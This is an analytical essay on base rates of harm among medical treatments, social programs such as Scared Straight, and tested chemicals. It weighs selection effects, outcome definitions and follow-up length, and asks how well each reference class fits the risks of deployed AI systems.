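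Chance can also inflate the count. At the usual significance threshold, about 14 of the 577 treatments would appear harmful even if all of them were harmless. But the count could also be too low, because Howick and colleagues recorded only the first harm that each review listed, and small trials often miss real harm.

### Harm that outweighs the benefit

The 8.1% and 22% figures measure harms without weighing them against benefits. A drug that prevents strokes but causes nausea counts as harmful in both, even if nearly every patient would choose to take it. Only 2 of the 127 significant harms were increases in deaths.

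Trials that compare treatments on their main outcome come closer to measuring net harm. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, examined 85 comparisons from 51 trials. A British public program that publishes all its results funded the trials, so unfavorable findings were not left unpublished. The new treatment did significantly better than the old one in 19% of comparisons and significantly worse in 5%. In an earlier analysis of 654 comparisons from trials by the US National Cancer Institute, the new treatment did significantly better in 27% and significantly worse in 7%.

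A rate of 5% to 7% is only a rough guide to net harm. Most of the British comparisons were between two active treatments, so patients who got the worse one may still have been better off than with no treatment. The main outcome is also usually the treatment's intended benefit, and a treatment can do well on that while causing serious side effects.

Treatments in wide use can fail too. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals", cases in which a trial showed that an established practice was no better than an older or lesser one. These made up 13% of the 3,017 articles on randomized trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices.

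Many of the reversed practices were only useless, but some did more harm than good. Guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of the patients who wore the stockings, compared with 1% of the others.

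### New drugs after approval

The figures of 1.4% and 32% come from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). The study followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, including 39 biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms). Follow-up ran until February 2017, with a median of 11.7 years. The study looked for withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications, which alert doctors and the public to a newly found risk.

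Of the drugs studied, 71 (32%) had at least one boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. If only withdrawals count as harm, the rate is 1.4%.

| Harm rate | Cases | What counts as harm | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 3 of 222 new drugs | Withdrawal for safety | Median of 11.7 years |
| 8.1% | 127 of 1,567 treatments | Significant harm in a review; treatments without figures count as harmless | Length of the studies |
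| 22% | 127 of 577 treatments with figures on harm | Significant harm in a review | Length of the studies |
| 32% | 71 of 222 new drugs | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | Median of 11.7 years |

The lowest and highest rates describe the same 222 drugs over the same years, and the highest is 24 times the lowest only because it uses a different definition of the outcome. The two middle rates count the same 127 harmful treatments but use different denominators, which makes one 2.7 times the other.

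All four are rates per treatment, not per patient. A drug may carry a boxed warning for a reaction that kills one patient in 50,000 and still prevent far more deaths than it causes. A warning can also reduce harm by helping doctors avoid giving the drug to the patients most at risk.

### What later studies found

Studies since 2017 have mostly covered narrower groups of drugs, and some of their rates look much worse than 32%. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 American drugs for rare diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit. In both studies, 69% of the drugs had later safety changes.

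| Outcome | Rare-disease drugs (Fan and colleagues) | Cancer drugs approved early (Mooghali and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety | 0 of 214 (0%) | 2 of 52 (3.8%) |
| First boxed warning | 8 (3.7%) | 2 (3.8%) |
| Boxed warning added or strengthened | 31 (14.5%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Any safety change counted | 148 (69.2%) | 36 (69.2%) |

The rate for rare-disease drugs can thus range from 0% to 69%, depending on the outcome definition. Inconsistent definitions can also make similar groups look different. Fan and colleagues report new boxed warnings for 3.7% of their drugs, and Mooghali and colleagues report them for 11.5% of their cancer drugs. But four of the six cancer drugs with new boxed warnings already had one. If we count only drugs that had none before, the rates are almost the same.

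The 69% includes ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so it also isn't evidence that drugs have become more dangerous since their study. Under their definition, between 6 and 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (12% to 23%) would count, depending on how many had more than one kind of event. That is lower than the 32% in Downing's study, although many of these cancer drugs had been on the market for less time.

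Withdrawals for safety are still rare. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 19 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 (3.6%) left the market for safety reasons. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports one such withdrawal among 498 medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023 (0.2%). The newest of these medicines had been on sale for only about two years, so the rate may rise.

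The European count also depends on the reasons companies give. Of the 498 medicines, 42 left the market, and companies cited commercial reasons for 41 of them. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs removed from the American market since 1955. The FDA banned 78 of them, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88. Some of the 88, such as the painkiller pirprofen, damaged the liver, so a count of official bans would miss them. In other cases, side effects made a drug less competitive, and it is impossible to say whether the manufacturer withdrew it for safety or commercial reasons.

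### Waiting longer and looking harder

Longer follow-up raises the measured rate of harm. Among the 71 affected drugs in Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. A study that followed each drug for only that long would have found about half of them and reported a rate of roughly 16%. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 cancer drugs that had been on sale for at least ten years. Of these, 95% had received a new warning of some kind, and 81% had received one five or more years after approval.

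The definition of the outcome can affect a harm rate more than the length of follow-up does. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Downing's figure is higher, at 32% over less than half that time, probably in part because the earlier estimate leaves out safety communications.

Some harms cannot appear until years after a trial. The one European medicine withdrawn for safety was ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin. Before approval, 1,165 people had used it, for at most three days. It was later associated with skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020, eight years after approval.

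Looking harder for harm also raises the recorded rate. In Mooghali's study, the FDA had told the makers of 13 drugs to analyze safety as part of the follow-up studies required for early approval. Of these drugs, 12 (92%) later had a safety change, compared with 24 of the other 39 (62%). The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, so better monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

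Howick's data show a similar pattern. Of the treatments with high-quality evidence on harm, 18 of 33 (55%) showed significant harm, compared with only 13 of 156 (8%) of those with very low-quality evidence. Part of this gap arises because the grading system marks down imprecise results, which are rarely significant. Still, many of the treatments that showed no significant harm had only weak evidence on harm.

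Doctors under-report drug reactions, which also lowers the count of safety events. Downing told Brennan (2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs*) that the study could not show whether the "right number" of safety events were coming to light. The 32% rate could reflect dangerous drugs, good monitoring or both.

### Which treatments get into the samples

Downing's sample contains only drugs that had passed their trials, so the 32% is probably too low for a product that nobody has screened. Some of the results suggest how much screening matters. Drugs that the FDA approved early, on indirect evidence, had 2.2 times as many later safety events as other drugs, and those it approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times as many. Haste alone doesn't explain these differences, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which may have been the easy cases,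 had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

The direction of the selection effect is harder to determine for the Cochrane figures. Researchers test treatments they think might work and seldom run trials of anything that obviously injures people, which lowers the measured rate of harm. Treatments with dramatic benefits may also be missing, because doctors adopt them without a systematic review. Howick and colleagues acknowledge this but note that such treatments are very rare. Leaving out a few of them would raise the harm rate only slightly.

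### How far medicine resembles AI

A new drug is tested in trials on people before it reaches patients, who usually get it through a doctor who knows they are taking it. The European medicines had been studied in a median of 1,787 people before approval, and those for rare diseases in a median of 333. Regulators and companies also planned extra safety monitoring after approval for 82% of the European medicines. AI medical devices go through some of this, and regulators record their recalls, but a general chatbot can reach the public without any comparable trial.

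Drug trials are too small to find rare harms, and a fast release makes this more serious. Suppose a product injures one user in 10,000. A trial of 1,787 people has only about a 16% chance of including even one injury. If doctors then prescribe the product to 100,000 patients in its first year, about 10 will be injured while evidence accumulates. If a company instead releases it to 10 million people in a week, about 1,000 will be injured. The injuries may be noticed sooner in the second case, but only if someone connects them with the product.

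Unlike drug companies, AI companies can test a system on millions of simulated conversations before release, count its uses almost exactly, and correct or withdraw a faulty version within hours. But simulated conversations cannot show what happens to a person who relies on the system for years, and usage counts do not show which users were harmed.

Frequent updates make long-term follow-up of AI models difficult. A drug usually contains the same active substance ten years after approval, so all the warnings issued in that time concern one product. In Downing's study, the median time to the first problem among affected drugs was 4.2 years. A company that replaces its AI model every six months would release eight new versions in that time. Researchers who find harm after that long may be unable to tell which version caused it, or whether the current version still does.

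The 1.4% is therefore a poor estimate for most AI systems, because it depends on strict testing before release and on companies and regulators removing dangerous products afterwards. The 32% is closer to what AI forecasters usually want to know, which is how often a serious risk emerges after release. But it can't be compared directly with a count of official warnings about AI, because if no authority has to issue such warnings, a chatbot could do a great deal of harm and still have a rate of zero under Downing's definition.

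## Rates of harm in social programs

Most social programs can start without an approval process like the one for drugs, so evidence of their harm comes mainly from the few that researchers have chosen to test. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, looked for harm in 15 reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. The reviews covered 574 studies of crime prevention programs, from anti-bullying lessons to boot camps, all with comparison groups.

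The studies gave 645 separate estimates of a program's effect on offending. Offending fell significantly in 232 (36%), did not change significantly in 391 (61%) and rose significantly in 22 (3.4%). The count excludes the Cambridge-Somerville study because none of the 15 reviews included it.

Of the 22 harmful results, 15 came from unpublished reports and dissertations, so a search of published work alone would have found only 7. Welsh and Rocque see this as support for McCord's view that harmful results often stay out of journals. But they do not report how many of the other 552 studies were unpublished. If two-thirds of them were, journals were no less likely to print harmful results than other results.

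### How many harmful results chance would produce

Welsh and Rocque called a result harmful if people in the program offended more than the comparison group and the difference was statistically significant by the conventional test. That test normally allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, split evenly between apparent benefit and apparent harm, so a program with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking harmful. If none of the 645 estimates reflected a real effect, we would still expect about 16 of them to look harmful (645 × 0.025), and there would be about a 9% chance of 22 or more.

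Many of the programs did have an effect, though, since chance alone would produce only about 16 beneficial results and the studies found 232. A program that really reduces crime will seldom look harmful, so there are probably fewer than 16 false alarms. If the studies detected every real effect, the 391 null results would be 95% of the cases with no effect. There would then be about 412 such cases, and about 10 of them would look harmful by chance. That would leave 12 real cases of harm, or 1.8%. Allowing for chance therefore reduces the 3.4% to somewhere between 1% and 2%.

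Some types of program had far more harmful results than chance would explain.

| Type of program | Estimates | Less offending | No significant change | More offending | Harmful results expected if no program had any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight (prison visits) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 1.4 |
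| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All 15 types | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 | 16 |

Welsh and Rocque blame poor implementation for the harmful drug court results, because drug courts reduce reoffending on average. They concede that the original studies give few details about implementation. Chance is a simpler explanation, since it could account for most of the five results.

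They suspect that boot camps rest on the mistaken theory that discipline and exercise prevent crime. But in some of the studies, the comparison group got drug counseling or schooling while the boys in the camp exercised. Those camps may have been worse than counseling or schooling without being worse than no program at all.

Their third explanation is deviancy training, which McCord came to favor for the Cambridge-Somerville results. All four harmful programs for juveniles brought them together in groups, but so do many programs that work. Five of the harmful programs for adults treated people individually, so deviancy training can't easily explain the harm they did.

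Other weaknesses in the data could bias the rate in either direction. Of the 22 studies that found harm, 19 did not assign people to the program at random. If courts sent the more hardened offenders to boot camp, the camp would look harmful even if it had no effect. On the other hand, evaluators of crime programs usually follow people for only 6 or 12 months, and Welsh and Rocque counted only offending. A program that led to heavy drinking or early death would not appear among the 22 unless it also raised crime.

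### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began aggressively describing prison life to teenage visitors, with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 American jurisdictions copied the program. It was cheap (one version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant), it appealed to people who wanted to be tough on crime, and it gave prisoners a way to do some good.

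The documentary had no control group. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine trials that did, with 946 young people in total. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the teenagers who visited the prison committed new offenses within six months, compared with 11% of the controls. Since 89% of the controls committed no new offenses in six months, the film's 94% success rate over three months may have been little better than the result of doing nothing.

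Seven of the trials reported how many teenagers reoffended. Visitors reoffended at a higher rate in all seven, although the difference was significant in only two. When Petrosino and colleagues combined the trials, the odds of reoffending were 1.72 times as high for visitors (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 30% of a group would reoffend without a visit, about 42% (33% to 53%) would reoffend after one. Some agencies in the New Jersey trial did not follow the random assignment, but the odds ratio without that trial is still significant, at 1.47.

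A later review, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge et al., 2021), combined 13 studies and found an effect on delinquency of −0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. On the same scale, the odds ratio of 1.72 would be about −0.30. The later review included studies without random assignment, self-reported offenses, and later follow-ups. Later follow-ups can reveal slow effects, but they also lose participants. In a Virginia trial, 55% of the sample had dropped out after a year. Neither review found a trial more recent than 1992, so we know little about current versions of the program. It probably does not prevent crime, and it may well increase it.

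Van der Put and colleagues also found that the visits improved attitudes toward crime. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because in a California trial the visitors did better than the controls on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of the visitors were later arrested, compared with 67% of the controls. Satisfaction with the program is also weak evidence. Participants, parents and teachers in an Illinois trial unanimously supported the program, although the visitors had somewhat more contact with the police afterwards than the controls. When the poor results from California came out, officials ended the evaluation but kept the program.

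Scared Straight is a standard example of a well-intentioned program that caused harm. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses it in *Social Programs That Just Don't Work*, alongside a school voucher experiment and a program of home visits by case managers. Those two had little or no effect, which is far more typical, but few people have heard of them. In Welsh and Rocque's data, 2 of the 7 Scared Straight results were harmful (29%), compared with an overall rate of 3.4%. Someone who treats Scared Straight as a typical social program would overestimate the risk of harm by a factor of about eight.

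### Most tested programs do little

In 2008, David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American group that had reviewed hundreds of program evaluations, estimated in *Proven programs are the exception, not the rule* that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously tested programs have small or no effects, or in some cases negative ones. One study of after-school programs at 26 elementary schools found no academic benefit but more suspensions and other disciplinary problems.

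In 2017, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours checked this estimate in *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, which cites a survey of 90 education programs tested in trials commissioned by a US government institute. About 90% of the programs had weak or no positive effects. For employment and training programs, the figure was about 75%. These percentages aren't harm rates, because they combine programs that did nothing with programs that made matters worse.

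80,000 Hours roughly estimates that "perhaps 1-10%" of social programs have negative effects. Welsh and Rocque's 3.4% falls within that range, as does a British figure that 80,000 Hours reports, in which 2 of 31 types of educational program (6%) had negative effects.

These rates all describe tested programs. Eva Vivalt, who founded a research group on international aid, told 80,000 Hours that perhaps only 1–2% of programs go through a randomized trial. Researchers tend to test the programs they find promising, so the rest are probably worse. If 5% of tested programs and 10% of untested ones did harm, and 2% of all programs were tested, the overall rate would be 9.9%, almost the same as the rate for untested programs.

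### Trials that never reach a journal

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured how much trials published in journals overstate the effects of nudges, which are small changes in how people see a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. They obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units" that work with government agencies. In 126 of these trials, with over 23 million participants, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

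They estimated that a trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. Small samples made the distortion worse. The typical group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials, and a small trial reaches significance only if the effect is large or the researchers are lucky. The final version, *RCTs to Scale* (2022), attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication combined with small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

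Publication bias can make harm look either rarer or more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs work, 75 have no effect and 5 do harm, and that journals publish every success but only a tenth of the null results. If they also publish only a tenth of the harmful results, the published harm rate is about 2%, compared with a true rate of 5%. If they publish all the harmful results because these are surprising, the published rate is about 15%. In both cases, most of the unpublished results are null.

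### Success and the absence of an effect

Harmless interventions include both successes, such as iodized salt, and programs that changed nothing, such as an ineffective job-training course. Disasters are overrepresented in the record, but in social policy the missing cases are probably not mostly successes. Of Welsh and Rocque's 623 results without significant harm, 391 (63%) showed no significant benefit either. Correcting for the missing cases should therefore lower our estimate of how often programs do harm, but it gives much less reason to expect a new program to help.

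80,000 Hours thinks that over 80% of individual projects fail to deliver a reasonable benefit for their cost. Out of 100 projects, at most about 20 work, and between 1 and 10 do harm. There are up to 20 successes per harmful project if 1 does harm, but only two if 10 do. If the typical harm were three times as large as the typical benefit, trying projects at random would be worthwhile at the lower rate of harm but not at the higher one.

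A null result also doesn't rule out harm. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 30% of both groups reoffend. The 95% confidence interval for the program's effect runs from about 13 percentage points fewer reoffenders to 13 points more, so the program could have done serious harm that the trial didn't detect. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,800 people in each group.

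A program's average effect can hide harm even in a large trial. Welsh, Zane and Mears (2024), in *Evidence-based policy in a new era of crime and violence prevention*, note that rehabilitation may help people at high risk of crime and harm those at low risk. If a program lowered reoffending by 10 points in the high-risk third of its participants and raised it by 5 points in the rest, the average effect would be zero. An evaluator who wants to call a program harmless should therefore decide in advance what size of harm would matter, make the trial large enough to detect it, and check the effect on each main group separately.

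### AI systems that work through people

An AI tutor or companion resembles a social program because its effect depends on how people respond to it. For example, a student may use a tutor to learn algebra or to avoid learning it.

One of Anderson's examples, a 2007 randomized study of 16 leading educational software products, is especially close to AI. Many of the products had won awards, but students who used them did no better on average in reading or math than students in ordinary classes. Today's AI tutors are far more capable, so they could help or harm students more. The study still shows that expert approval and wide use are weak evidence that a product works.

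Technology companies can test their products much more easily than school districts can test their programs. 80,000 Hours cites 13,000 randomized trials at Google and Microsoft, of which 80–90% reportedly found no significant effect. Such trials help prevent accidents only if they measure the relevant harm. For example, a company that tracks only how often users return to an AI companion will not learn whether they have stopped seeing their friends.

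Social programs are a poor reference class for driverless cars or for AI agents that can delete files, because accidents with those systems are usually quick and easy to see. Also, many people in crime programs were already in trouble and had little choice about taking part, unlike most chatbot users.

AI products can also reach far more people than social programs do. Welsh and Rocque's 22 studies with harmful effects had about 25,000 participants in total, including the comparison groups, while a single companion app can have millions of users.

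## Rates of harm among chemicals

As with social programs, most of what we know about harm from chemicals comes from the few that researchers chose to test. For one large set of tests, we know why the testers chose each chemical, so we can measure how much their choices raised the rate of harm among the chemicals tested.

### Rodent cancer tests

The US National Cancer Institute and National Toxicology Program look for cancer risks by giving chemicals to rats and mice, usually for two years. A test normally covers four groups, the males and females of each species. *The carcinogenesis bioassay in perspective* (Fung, Barrett and Huff, 1995) analyzed the results for 400 chemicals. The agencies had picked 267 of them on suspicion of causing cancer, and the other 133 only because industry produced a lot of them or many people came into contact with them.

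| Reason for testing | Chemicals | Cancer in at least one group | Cancer in both species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 267 | 68% | 83 (31%) |
| Production or exposure only | 133 | 20% | 9 (6.8%) |
| All | 400 | 52% | 92 (23%) |

The abstract gives 187 as the number of suspects that caused cancer, which would be 70% of the suspects. The other percentages imply about 182, so 187 is probably a misprint. *What Do Animal Cancer Tests Tell Us About Human Cancer Risk?* (Gold, Slone and Ames, 1998) cites an earlier count of 379 chemicals from the same program, with rates of 68% for suspects and 21% for the rest.

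The 52% is an average of two very different rates, and it is high mainly because two-thirds of the tested chemicals were suspects. Applying it to the 75,000 chemicals then in commercial use gives an estimate of about 39,000 that cause cancer in rodents. If untested chemicals resemble the 133, the number is about 15,000, so the first estimate is 2.6 times too high. For cancer in both species, which is stronger evidence of a danger to people, the overall rate is 3.4 times too high.

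By the selection formula, these figures mean that a chemical that causes cancer in rodents was about four times as likely to be tested as one that does not. This imbalance is much smaller than the one in newspaper coverage of deaths, but it was enough to make carcinogens a majority of the chemicals tested when they are a minority of all chemicals.

### How firm the 20% is

The 133 chemicals are not a random sample of all chemicals, and even if they were, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 14% to 28%. The 20% figure may also be too low because, according to Gold and colleagues, the program's staff sorted the 379 chemicals into suspects and others after the tests were over. For 27 of the chemicals, the staff's labels matched the results 81% of the time, better than any of the experts who had predicted the results in advance. Gold and colleagues call this odd. Hindsight bias could explain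 it, since people who know that a chemical caused tumors may easily conclude that the agency had suspected it. If the labels for the 400 have the same problem, the rate for chemicals that nobody suspected is between 20% and 52%.

Johnson (2003), in *How many high production chemicals are rodent carcinogens?*, found that 60% of 128 high-volume chemicals in the same testing program caused cancer in rodents. This is compatible with the 20% figure because Johnson counted high-volume chemicals regardless of why they were tested, including suspected carcinogens, which Fung and colleagues' 133 exclude.

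An older series of tests gave a much lower rate. In 1969, researchers tested 119 chemicals, mostly widely used pesticides, and judged that 11 (9%) caused cancer. But they used only mice, in groups of 18 instead of the usual 50, and stopped after 18 months. Other researchers later retested 34 of the chemicals not judged carcinogenic, and 16 (47%) caused cancer.

Gold and colleagues doubt that selection explains much of the high overall rate. In tests published outside the two agencies, where researchers chose chemicals for many reasons, 50% of 1,006 chemicals caused cancer. This is weak evidence, since those researchers may also have preferred chemicals they suspected of causing cancer, and journals may have preferred positive results. Drugs provide stronger evidence. Companies avoid developing drugs they expect to cause cancer, yet 48% of 221 drugs in a German and Dutch database of marketing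 applications caused cancer in animals.

### The argument about high doses

Gold and Ames think about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in these tests because the doses are so high. Testers give some animals the maximum tolerated dose, the largest dose that should not reduce their weight by more than 10% or shorten their lives through causes other than cancer. A dose that large can keep killing cells, and other cells then divide to replace them. Normal metabolism leaves about a million damaged spots in the DNA of each rat cell. If a cell divides before repairing this damage, the damage can become a permanent mutation, which can lead to cancer.

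On this account, a chemical can cause tumors at a high dose without damaging DNA itself, and a dose too small to kill cells might cause none. People often get doses hundreds of thousands of times smaller than those in the tests. Gold and colleagues note that 43% of the rodent carcinogens in their data did not cause mutations in bacteria. In studies of 15 chemicals, all nine that caused cancer also sped up cell division in the affected tissue, and none of the other six did.

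Natural chemicals cause cancer in rodent tests about as often as synthetic ones. Of 28 chemicals from roasted coffee that researchers had tested, 19 (68%) were positive. Few people would conclude that coffee is a major cause of human cancer. If the tests cannot distinguish coffee from a serious industrial hazard, a positive result alone gives little idea of how dangerous a chemical is.

Melnick, Thayer and Bucher (2007) reply in *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* that small experiments need high doses. If a low dose gives cancer to one animal in 1,000, a group of 50 animals has only about a 5% chance of including any cases, but the same risk across a million people would mean 1,000 cancers. Melnick and colleagues, who worked at a US government institute for environmental health, add that every known human carcinogen adequately studied in animals has caused cancer in them.

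They also want researchers to test any theory that explains away a bad result. When the solvent trichloroethylene caused liver cancer in mice, some researchers blamed a stabilizer that manufacturers had added to it. A later study without the stabilizer gave a similar result.

As evidence for a safe lower dose, Gold and colleagues report that in about half of the organs where a chemical caused tumors, the increase was statistically significant at the maximum dose but not at half of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same result would happen often even if the risk rose in a straight line with the dose. Suppose 10% of untreated animals get tumors, 20% of those on half the dose and 30% of those on the full dose. With 50 animals per group, a test has about a 70% chance of detecting the increase at the full dose but only a 30% chance at half the dose.

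The point about known human carcinogens shows only that dangerous chemicals usually fail the test, but a regulator needs to know how many of the chemicals that fail are dangerous. The same confusion arises with warnings before a disaster. Both sides could be right, since the tests could catch most human carcinogens while many of the other chemicals they catch are harmless at ordinary doses.

The tests can also miss cancers, because the standard test begins several weeks after birth and ends after two years. *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* (Huff, Jacobson and Davis, 2008) proposes starting before birth and continuing for 30 months or until the animals die naturally.

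So neither 20% nor 52% is a rate of human harm. Fung and colleagues predicted that fewer than 5–10% of chemicals in commerce would turn out to be likely human carcinogens. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed 5 of the study's 400 chemicals as carcinogenic to humans and 10 as probably carcinogenic, and none of these 15 came from the group of 133. But these classifications often depend on studies of exposed people, which nobody has done for most chemicals. All of these figures also leave out birth defects, poisoning and damage to wildlife, because they cover only cancer.

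### Twenty-two evaluations, twenty-two risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA's *Now Available* (2025) gives the total as 86,862, of which 42,578 are in use in the United States. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA has had to evaluate high-priority chemicals and decide whether each poses an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment.

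By October 22, 2026, the EPA had completed risk evaluations of 22 chemicals and published drafts for another 10, according to its *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*. The 22 make up about one in 1,900 of the chemicals in use.

The EPA found that all 22 chemicals posed an unreasonable risk. The law requires the agency to restrict a chemical after such a finding, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) shows that it has issued or must still issue a rule for 21 of them. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026) reports that the EPA found an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses of the remaining chemical, which is used to make PVC plastic. A few of the findings may change. For example, the EPA is reconsidering the science behind its evaluation of the solvent 1,4-dioxane.

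The EPA evaluates the chemicals that worry it most. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that at least half of the chemicals under evaluation must come from the agency's 2014 Work Plan, a list of chemicals it had already singled out for assessment. If the 22 were instead a random sample, they would imply that at least 85% of the chemicals in use pose an unreasonable risk. But even if only 1% of the chemicals in use, or about 426, pose an unreasonable risk, an agency that is good at setting priorities could start with 22 of those and report a rate of 100%. The evaluations establish only that the rate among all chemicals in use is at least 0.05%.

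The outcome definition is also broad, because a chemical counts as an unreasonable risk even if only some of its uses pose one. For example, a chemical that endangers factory workers counts even if the consumer products containing it are safe. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates* (2026) reports that the EPA's findings on these chemicals, which soften plastics, depended on "specific conditions of use".

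New chemicals are a less selected group, because companies generally have to submit them for review before making them. From January to late June 2026, the EPA found only 13 chemicals, microorganisms or new uses "not likely" to pose an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, it found that the chemical or new use "may" pose one. Using new chemicals avoids testing mainly suspects, but "may" is too weak a finding to give a rate of harm, because a reviewer with little data can reach it about almost anything.

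### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often argue that governments restrict chemicals and other products that later prove safe. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such claims from books, articles, websites and interviews. They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

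They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and searched the scientific literature if neither existed. Four of the 88 cases passed.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
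| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a warning label in 1977, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people. Ames and Gold's critics have to accept that relying on animal tests can lead to this kind of mistake.

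In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal blight to ruin much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before. The third false alarm was American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Hansen and Tickner accepted this case as a false alarm only for consumers, since they could not rule out risks to workers.

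The fourth was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. A soldier had died in an outbreak of a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and experts feared an epidemic. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The precaution was therefore itself a medical intervention that caused harm.

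Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, but the rate in their data is very uncertain. Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, were false alarms, and another 32 were unresolved. If all of those eventually proved harmless, the rate would be 41%. It is also hard to become highly confident that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens.

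Their definition also excludes false warnings that regulators ignored. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case does not count because no government stopped the vaccinations. Excluding such cases makes sense for judging regulators, but not for estimating how often warnings are wrong.

A more basic problem with the sample is that a few critics supplied most of the 88 cases. Just two sources, Lieberman and Kwon's work on health scares and Milloy's, account for 43 of them. These writers chose cases to support an argument, and often chose badly, as the inclusion of acid rain and second-hand smoke suggests. Their bad examples count against them, but can't be used to estimate how many false alarms they missed. Needless restrictions may also attract little notice, because nobody can identify who would have benefited from a product that never appeared.

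The list of missed hazards was selective too, because the European Environment Agency commissioned its case studies mainly to draw lessons from late action on hazards such as asbestos and leaded petrol. In *More or less precaution?*, Gee counts 34 case studies in the agency's two volumes, only five of which describe precautionary action. Comparing the other 29 with Hansen and Tickner's four would mostly reflect what the two groups of authors were interested in. To find out which error is more common, researchers would need a list of all the suspected hazards that regulators considered in some period, including those they decided not to restrict.

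Even if false alarms have reliably been rare, that would not settle whether regulators should be more cautious. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have raised few false alarms because they usually demand strong evidence before acting. If so, acting on weaker evidence would prevent some harms but also produce more false alarms, and the past rate would not show how many more because it was measured under the stricter standard. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

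### How far chemicals resemble AI

Chemicals are a useful comparison for AI systems that companies release widely before anyone knows their long-term effects. Hansen and Tickner recommend particular care with large-scale introductions because of "unknown unknowns". In the swine flu campaign, a rare side effect became a national problem because so many people had the vaccine.

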